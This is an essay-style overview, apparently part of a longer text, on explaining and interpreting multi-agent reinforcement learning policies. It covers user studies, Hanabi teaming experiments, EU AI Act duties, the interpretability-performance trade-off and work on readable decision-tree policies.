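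A drawback of the filter is that the user supplies part of the answer. The designers knew before training that a rescue takes two robots, because that is a rule of the task, so an answer that repeats it reveals little about how the policy decides. The conditions are also only correlations. The drone's network may respond to some other cue that coincides with detecting the victim, as the Pong agents responded to the opponent's paddle. An answer can therefore help a user predict what the team will do without accurately describing what causes its behavior.

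### Checking a plan that someone else prefers

People often want to know why a team did not follow a different plan. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) let the user propose a sequence of tasks and check whether the trained team would ever carry them out in that order.

In one example, the robots' plan is for robots II and III to fight the fire, robots I and II to remove the obstacle, and robots I and III to rescue the victim. The user proposes that robots I and II remove the obstacle first, then robot I rescues the victim alone, and finally robots II and III fight the fire. The program searches the map of recorded behaviour for a path that matches the user's plan. If it finds none, it runs the policy again from the situations that came closest to that plan, in case the first recordings missed something. If there is still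 no match, it explains the first failure, corrects that part of the plan and checks again. Here it reports that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim.

A match proves that the plan is possible, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is impossible. The experiments used ten extra runs of up to 50 steps. If the team followed the user's plan in 1 per cent of such runs, the plan would not appear in any of the ten about 90 per cent of the time.

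The word "cannot" in these explanations is also ambiguous. The program reports that the robots cannot remove the obstacle until the fire is out, because the fire was already out in every recorded case in which they removed it. The fire may block the way, or the team may have learned a fixed order. The recordings look the same in both cases, but someone waiting for the obstacle to move would consider the first a good reason and the second a poor one. A developer could distinguish them by testing in the simulator whether the robots can remove the obstacle while the fire is burning.

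### Agents with no common clock

Both methods assume access to the state of the whole team at each moment. When agents act on their own, each may record only its own tasks, and it may be unclear whether one robot finished before another. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combine these separate records in a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow from each task to the tasks known to follow it.

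Suppose robot 1 completes task A and then does task C together with robot 2, while robot 3 completes task B. The records show that A came before C, but B could have happened at any time. The answer to "When do robots 1 and 2 complete task C?" is that A must be complete and B *may* need to be. This is more accurate than a definite answer, but it can become uninformative. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions the program extracted were uncertain.

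For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, a diagram has only 8 points, compared with 534 in the graphs of an adapted single-agent method. But a diagram covers one episode, while the 534 points cover all 100 episodes, and each episode produced a different diagram. An operator who wants to know what the team generally does therefore needs to see more than one diagram.

### Better predictions or better impressions

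In all three papers, volunteers answered questions about the robots with the new explanations and with a simpler alternative. They also rated both on seven qualities, including satisfaction and trust.

| Year | People | Comparison | Correct answers | Rated significantly better on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 116 | summary chart / animation | 1.8 / 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 qualities |
| 2022 | 116 | filtered / unfiltered answers | 5.2 / 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
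| 2023 | 88 | all failures explained / first failure only | 3.1 / 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| 2026 | 20 | Hasse summaries / separate graphs | 4.25 / 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| 2026 | 21 | answers with "may" / definite answers only | higher for all three kinds of question | 7 of 7 |

Participants said that they felt informed, and they also completed tasks that tested their understanding. In a typical task, they read an explanation of when a robot rescues a victim, then looked at a new map and predicted whether the robot would rescue a victim there. The gains in accuracy are large, but the 2022 paper overstates its statistical certainty because it treats several answers from the same person as independent.

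The comparisons are less impressive than the scores, because no group worked without an explanation and some of the alternatives left out information that people needed. In the 2023 study, the simpler method explained only the first flaw in a plan. Half the plans had several flaws, and people could not answer the example question without knowing the second. They averaged 0.6 out of 4, below what yes-or-no guessing would give, because they could also answer "not sure". The studies show that people can use complete explanations of this kind, but not how much better they would predict a team than if they had watched it for a while.

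Ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The 2022 summary charts doubled the number of correct answers, yet people rated them significantly higher only for completeness. This matters for studies that collect only ratings. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, reduced a StarCraft battle of 254 steps to 26 entries, such as moving north or attacking a particular enemy. They report over 80 per cent agreement that the explanations were clear, useful and satisfying, but they did not test whether anyone could predict the next battle.

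An agent's ability to answer questions does not guarantee better teamwork either. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, had 279 people walk to a workstation while an agent guessed which one they were heading for and fetched the right tool. Only some participants could see the agent's current guesses. Seeing them made no significant difference to the number of steps, the time taken or the satisfaction scores. In written comments, people who saw the guesses described more deliberate strategies, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had a language model identify these themes and then checked its work.

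Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested a learned agent in Overcooked. One part of its policy chooses among 12 subtasks, such as fetching an onion, and another carries out the choice. Participants read the chosen subtask, heard it spoken, or received no explanation. The message accurately reports the current subtask but not why the agent chose it, and the agent may switch to another subtask a moment later. Among 38 people, explanations had no significant effect on performance, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit. Spoken explanations significantly weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent, while written ones did not. The researchers suspect that a voice leads people to expect a partner who can keep to a plan.

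### Hanabi with a human partner

A partner can also be easy to work with because its behaviour makes sense without an explanation. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), compared two such partners: a neural network trained with Other-Play, the method that discourages private codes, and SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules based on human players' conventions. The 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

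The scores did not differ significantly, but people's opinions of the agents did. In the final comparison, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. They were evenly split only on mental effort, partly because some had given up trying to cooperate with the network. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." The difference in trust emerged only when people compared the agents directly, as their trust ratings after individual games did not differ significantly.

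Experienced players criticized the network most harshly, while novices rated the two agents about equally. The three people who reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the network all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with the network and 35 with SmartBot.

People saw SmartBot's moves, not its rules, so this is not evidence that they prefer a policy whose rules they can read. The moves fitted their expectations, and a neural network could in principle produce such moves too.

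A larger study supports this reading. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Networks trained with Off-Belief Learning, which limits private codes more strictly than Other-Play, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. They describe SmartBot's ratings as comparable with those of the Other-Play agent, so the study did not clearly replicate the earlier preference for SmartBot.

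The team's score again predicted people's ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20 once the researchers excluded an agent that played at random. Moves that looked senseless mattered disproportionately. Participants could press a button to flag a questionable move, and 43 per cent of the flags on played cards were for cards the agent should have known were unplayable. The researchers also estimate that an agent loses 9 of 35 rating points for each extra percentage point of moves that discard a card it knows to be playable. This is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than half a per cent of its moves.

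For a teammate, then, training a policy to avoid baffling moves may help more than explaining them afterwards. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems and whether people feel part of a team. But someone subject to a decision, such as the van driver, may see only one move and have no chance to get used to the policy.

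### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with these needs in separate articles. Articles 13 and 14 apply to "high-risk" systems, including those listed in Annex III. A deployer is an organisation that uses such a system.

| Article | Whom it serves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | deployers | enough transparency to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately |
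| 14 | people who oversee the system | the means to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 50 | people who interact with an AI system | notice that they are dealing with AI |
| 86 | people affected by certain decisions | an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments that changed the AI Act's dates, and the Council gave its final approval at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for Annex III systems, including human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also gives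 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

It is less clear how much force the right in Article 86 has before December 2027. The article belongs to a different chapter of the Act, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems on the Annex III list, and the other main rules for those systems do not apply yet.

The delay did not settle the argument about the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and writes that the delay has only given the EU more time.

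Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Whether a learned signal controller counts depends on what it does. If separate equipment already prevents conflicting green lights, a city might argue that the policy only shortens queues and is not a safety component. If the controller does count, Articles 13 and 14 apply, and the operator must be able to interpret the system. But Article 86 excludes this category, so the van driver would have no right to an explanation under the AI Act. Self-driving cars mostly fall under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

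Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a policy that people can read. Article 14 refers to available tools for interpreting a system's output, which leaves room for post-hoc explanations. For traffic lights, an explanation such as "the side street gets a green light when at least two vehicles are waiting there and the next junction is clear" could help an operator decide when to step in. The articles set no minimum accuracy for such explanations, but one based on recordings of ordinary weekdays may fail on the evening of a football match, when the operator needs it most. A post-hoc explanation could plausibly meet the duty if the supplier measured how often it predicts the policy correctly and stated the conditions in which it had been tested. A small decision tree that controls the signals directly would not need the accuracy measurement, because the tree is itself the policy.

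Article 86 of the EU AI Act could matter in a warehouse, where researchers are trying multi-agent learning with robots and human workers. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour. Suppose a policy uses each worker's recorded pace to assign routes, and one worker keeps getting the longest routes and loses a bonus as a result. If the effect on the worker is serious enough, the employer has to explain the main elements of the decision.

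A "why not" answer, such as "You did not get the short route because your recorded pace was below the threshold," explains a worker's route better than a summary of a hundred typical shifts, which only describes what usually happens. The employer could check this answer by rerunning the decision with only the recorded pace changed. If the assignment stays the same, the explanation is wrong, even if it sounds reasonable. This test requires a saved copy of the policy and a record of what every agent observed at the time, so the employer has to start saving both before anyone asks for an explanation.

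### Justification by testing

Some people argue, as the philosopher Alex John London did for medicine in 2019, that good test results justify a system better than an explanation can. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they were right to because they had good evidence that it worked. On this view, a regulator should ask how often a traffic policy causes harm, and a persuasive story about the policy's reasoning could even distract the regulator from the answer.

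Testing also gives a definite standard of proof. If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

n ≈ 3 / p

US drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car crashes no more often, a developer needs about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash. No comparable calculation exists for how good an explanation has to be.

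The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is a particular problem when several agents learn together. GIGAFLOW's policy achieved its low incident rate among copies of itself, and KataGo's wins against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness to the ring attack. If a city retrains the policy at one junction, the neighbouring policies face traffic that nobody has tested them on.

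Monitoring can cover part of this gap. A simple program outside the network could switch a junction to fixed timing whenever someone has waited two minutes. The city could then promise the van driver that nobody will wait much longer than that, and the promise would depend on a rule anyone can read rather than on the network. For many complaints about traffic lights, this guarantee would probably be more useful than an explanation of the network's decisions.

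Testing works less well for the warehouse worker. An employer can and should test whether the policy gives slower or older workers worse routes on average, but finding no difference would not explain why this worker lost a bonus. The AI Act also doesn't let deployers of high-risk systems choose between testing and explanation, since it requires testing, adequate accuracy and monitoring after release as well as transparency and human oversight.

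## Whether scale must cost interpretability

If a city could run its junctions as well with readable decision trees as with a neural network, it would avoid much of the work of justifying the network's decisions. Many researchers expect that it could not, at least with a large number of junctions. Part of that expectation follows from simple mathematics, but the rest has to be tested by measurement.

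### The gap between the best policies

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. Suppose that a policy counts as readable if it is a tree of depth 4 or less. Every readable policy is also a policy, so:

max J(π) over readable policies ≤ max J(π) over all policies

The gap is the difference between the two sides of the inequality. It cannot be negative, and it is zero if one of the best policies is readable. The inequality doesn't give the gap's size, which depends partly on the definition of "readable". Allowing trees of depth 10 cannot widen the gap, but such a tree can have 1,023 tests. For teams, the gap also depends on whether the limit applies to each agent or to all of them together. If a person can take in 60 tests in total, three robots can have 20 each, but twelve can have only five each.

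Experiments rarely measure this gap, because nobody knows the best possible return. They instead compare a readable policy with a trained network, which may be far from the best. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the best small tree scores 93 and a trained network scores 88. The gap is 7, yet the tree beats the network by 5. HYDRAVIPER's trees beat their expert networks in Ingolstadt, which was possible because those networks were not optimal. A tree that loses to a network is equally inconclusive, because the algorithm may have missed a better tree of the same size.

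Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use a formula that limits how much return a simple policy can lose when it imitates an expert. For rewards between 0 and 1:

J(simple) − J(expert) ≥ A − [γ / (2(1 − γ)³)] × D²

A is the average advantage of the simple policy's actions according to the expert's values, and it is negative when those actions are worse. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any one state, summed over actions. With a discount factor of 0.95, D² is multiplied by 3,800. If each policy always picks a single action in a given state and the two disagree in even one state, D is 2, and the formula allows a loss of more than 15,000. No policy can earn more than 20, so the formula guarantees nothing about such a tree. The formula is more useful as a training target, because it combines close imitation with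 extra weight on the decisions that matter most. Dispoto and colleagues also note that a simpler class of policies may be unable to match the expert at all.

### Where accurate readable models exist

Rudin criticises what she calls a blind belief in the trade-off. Her example is a chart from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. She also doubts that anyone could make such a chart fairly, since it might compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

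Her main evidence comes from practice, including her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms there differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. But because the team could interpret the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. She writes that she has never met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

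The usual reply to Rudin is that her applications, in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, mostly have named features. She makes the same qualification herself and accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Her cases are also predictions rather than policies, and none has several agents learning at once. Her argument therefore applies fairly well to Ingolstadt, where the inputs are queue lengths, and less well to a robot with a camera. The SCoBots outscored pixel-based agents in several Atari games, but that doesn't show her argument holds for camera images, because they got their objects from the console's memory.

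A mathematical result comes closer to reinforcement learning. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider an agent that has to get through a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions. They prove that some decision tree is an optimal policy and that its depth is at most proportional to:

log k + 2ᵈ

Doubling the number of obstacles adds only a fixed number of levels to this limit, but each extra dimension doubles the second term. That term is 4 on a flat surface and 8 in three-dimensional space. Treating the positions of ten robots on a flat surface as a single point would give 20 dimensions, and the term would exceed a million. The theorem does not cover teams, and because it sets only an upper limit, much smaller trees might suffice for them. Each test in these trees may also combine all the coordinates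 in a weighted sum, which is harder to follow than a test on one named quantity.

Readable policies sometimes have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short driving programs that behave like a trained network in a car-racing simulator. The programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to tracks outside the training set. A short program can memorise less detail about any one track. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports editable programs that matched their neural experts.

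### Measuring how readable a policy is

To estimate the gap, researchers need to decide which policies count as readable, but asking people is slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues instead rewrite each policy as a plain Python program with every calculation written out, then measure how long the program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. These measurements stand in for Lipton's two measures, the work behind one decision and the size of the whole model. Without the rewriting, policies of the same type took almost the same time to choose an action, even when one had far more parameters than another.

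Researchers trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate expert neural networks. These included weighted sums, decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes and tiny neural networks. Trees were quicker to follow than networks, but some networks took up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between reward and readability was a tiny network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong, so no type of policy was best everywhere. The least readable policies did not solve Pong.

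The number of inputs mattered most. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in this version, and half-cheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Kohler and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts the readability of good policies from properties of the task. The number of inputs accounted for 81 per cent of the model's total importance scores for decision time and 36 per cent for program size, while the number of actions accounted for 1 and 2 per cent respectively.

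Some of the increase in policy size comes from having more inputs and actions. A weighted-sum policy needs 126 numbers for Pong's 20 inputs and six actions, but 3,258 for Seaquest's 180 inputs and 18 actions. The Seaquest result also doesn't rule out a small policy that can solve the game, because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, and all of them learned by imitation.

All the tasks had a single agent, but the result suggests one way adding agents could make policies harder to read. In cooperative navigation with n robots and n targets, each robot observes 6n numbers, so each robot in a team of 30 would have as many inputs as the agent in Seaquest. Designers can avoid this by letting each robot observe only its nearest neighbours, as long as distant robots don't matter for the task.

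### Why the best small tree is hard to find

For ordinary prediction, Rudin describes the ideal tree as the one that minimises:

share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

If the penalty per leaf, λ, is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least 1 percentage point. Finding the tree that exactly minimizes error plus this penalty is computationally hard in the worst case, and no known method is fast on every large problem of this kind. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved a closely related hardness result in 1976.

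The number of possible decision trees grows rapidly with depth. If each of a robot's 18 inputs has ten possible thresholds, there are 180 possible tests. A full tree of depth 2 has three tests, so there are 180³ (about 5.8 million) ways to choose them. A full tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, and there are about 7 × 10³³ ways to choose those.

Most software avoids this search by adding one test at a time, always the one that improves the predictions most. That can fail when two inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a robot should move if its target and its teammate are on opposite sides, and wait if they are on the same side. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing only one of the two positions leaves even odds between moving and waiting. Neither test alone improves the predictions, so the software may start with an irrelevant one, although a tree with three tests would be right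 every time. Rudin writes that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

Exact methods can still work on real problems. CORELS, the program that produced the three-rule model of re-arrest, uses theorems to eliminate large groups of candidate rule lists without examining them. It found the best possible list for its Florida dataset in under a minute.

Decision trees are harder to optimise as policies than as predictors, because changing the action at one leaf changes the situations the agent gets into later. An algorithm therefore can't judge each leaf on a fixed set of examples. In a team, the change also affects the situations the other agents face. Three robots with depth-4 trees have about 3 × 10¹⁰¹ possible combinations of tests between them. Imitating an expert avoids this search by turning the task into prediction, but it risks copying a strategy that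 doesn't suit a small tree.

Finding the best neural policies for a team is also intractable in the worst case. In practice, though, training can improve a network in small steps because its output changes gradually with its weights. Replacing one test in a decision tree with another is a discrete change, so derivatives can't be used to choose the replacement.

### The case for studying the network directly

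Poupart and colleagues would analyse the network as it is. Their methods work during and after training and don't require a new architecture, which is an advantage for existing systems. They argue that readable designs are rigid, often perform worse and fail to capture behaviour that emerges among agents. They also argue that converting networks into simpler models takes too much computation and scales badly when one simple model has to cover everything a complex network does.

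These arguments come from a position paper, which doesn't measure how either approach scales with the number of agents. Many of its multi-agent applications, such as finding agents with similar roles, are proposals. There is also considerable research on readable policies. In a survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières counts 54 works on policies that are readable from the start and 34 on readable surrogates. The count of 54 is somewhat high, since it includes 20 works on hierarchical policies, only 12 of which focus on interpretability.

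Poupart and colleagues concede that direct analysis can mislead. They mention the shortcomings of saliency maps and other "interpretability illusions", and write that these methods often produce metrics with little predictive power. Researchers have no correct explanation to compare a proposed one with, and they have not agreed on standard tests.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features' automatic interpretability scores were about as high as those for trained models. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a feature plays any part in a useful computation.

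Yan and colleagues note that people must still manually review the 10,000 or more features of a typical sparse autoencoder. At one minute per feature, 10,000 features would take about four working weeks. The Sokoban analysis, which traced much of a planning circuit, also relied on people inspecting channels one by one, and it covered a single small network that acts alone.

Rudin proposed two rules that would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. For multi-agent policies, even the weaker rule would produce comparisons between black-box and interpretable methods, which are rare today.

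### More varied training and more readable features

Both positions assume that large-scale training makes a network no easier to interpret. One experiment suggests that increasing the variety of the training data, which is one kind of scale, can make it easier. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level.

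The researchers grouped the channels of the network's third convolutional layer into a few features, then calculated how each feature raised or lowered the estimated chance of success. Several features clearly corresponded to objects such as coins and buzzsaws. When the researchers edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the agent went from losing 0.37 per cent of levels to buzzsaws to losing 12.76 per cent, while its other losses hardly changed. But the original agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edited network evidently had other ways of detecting them.

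They then trained new networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two for each set size. Two researchers independently judged whether each of eight features per network was interpretable. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
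| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of the levels it had trained on. A network trained on only 100 levels could apparently memorise how long each one lasted, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. A network trained on 100,000 levels had to recognise the objects that matter in any level. Hilton and colleagues explain this difference with their diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop readable features at a particular level of abstraction when its training data vary enough at that level, but not otherwise. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules, and the researchers found readable features mainly in the layer that detects objects.

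The judgements were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct replication, but Filan (2024) provides related evidence in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*. He trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward, which is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The first network's squared error on new data was 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. But when he edited pictures so that the player jumped up to a coin overhead, the network's average prediction fell from 9.7 to 0.15. It also predicted rewards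 of 7 to 10 for random coloured pixels. Probes recovered the distance between the player and the coin only roughly, and Filan concludes that his tools did not give a solid understanding of how the networks work.

Varied levels and accurate predictions were therefore not enough to make these networks interpretable. The networks predicted rewards rather than choosing actions, so the result doesn't refute the diversity hypothesis. It may even be consistent with the hypothesis as worded, because the coin is always at the end of the level and the training data probably show little variety in how the player reaches it.

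In multi-agent learning, variety also comes from partners and opponents. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) varied both the levels and the population of agents. In some environments and with certain co-players, the improvements from this variety came at the expense of performance on the training levels. The study did not measure readability. The closest evidence on that is the Overcooked experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues, where probes decoded a partner's speed best from agents that had trained with many partners. This agrees with the diversity hypothesis, but a network with some readable features is still much harder to follow than a small tree.

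### Reward, computing time and labour

People who say that scale trades against interpretability may mean that readable policies earn less reward, take more computing time or require more human labour. Only some of these drawbacks are known to grow with the number of agents.

It is unknown whether interpretable policies must earn less reward than neural networks as the number of agents grows. Small decision trees earned less than neural networks in cooperative navigation with three robots and more at seven road junctions, but those tasks differ in far more than team size. Task difficulty clearly matters, since MAVIPER's trees lost far more of the experts' performance when they controlled two predators than when they controlled two defenders. A direct test would use one type of junction in road networks of, say, 7, 20 and 100 junctions, keep the depth of the trees fixed, and train both the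 trees and the neural networks until neither improved.

Computing time does grow. Fitting a tree for each agent adds a similar amount of work each time, but HYDRAVIPER's search for the worst joint action covers aⁿ combinations for n agents with a actions each. With groups of k agents, the number falls to:

(n / k) × aᵏ

Thirty junctions with three signals each have about 206 trillion possible combinations of signals, whereas six groups of five have 1,458 in total. Keeping the neural network does not entirely avoid this growth, because each added agent doubles the number of coalitions needed to compute exact Shapley values.

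The work of naming features depends mainly on how many kinds of agent there are. If 100 robots have the same sensors, a designer defines "distance to the nearest robot" once for all of them. The designer has to name new features for a robot with a different sensor or job. Rudin acknowledges that this work takes expertise that many organisations lack, but argues that for high-stakes decisions it costs less than a flawed model would.

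Reading the finished policies is a separate task, and it grows with the number of agents if each has its own tree. A shared tree keeps the number of tests constant, but an analyst still has to understand how the agents affect one another. Seven agents form 21 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. If the 100 agents are junctions on a 10-by-10 grid and only neighbours interact directly, the analyst has 180 interacting pairs to consider, although a traffic jam can spread through many of them.
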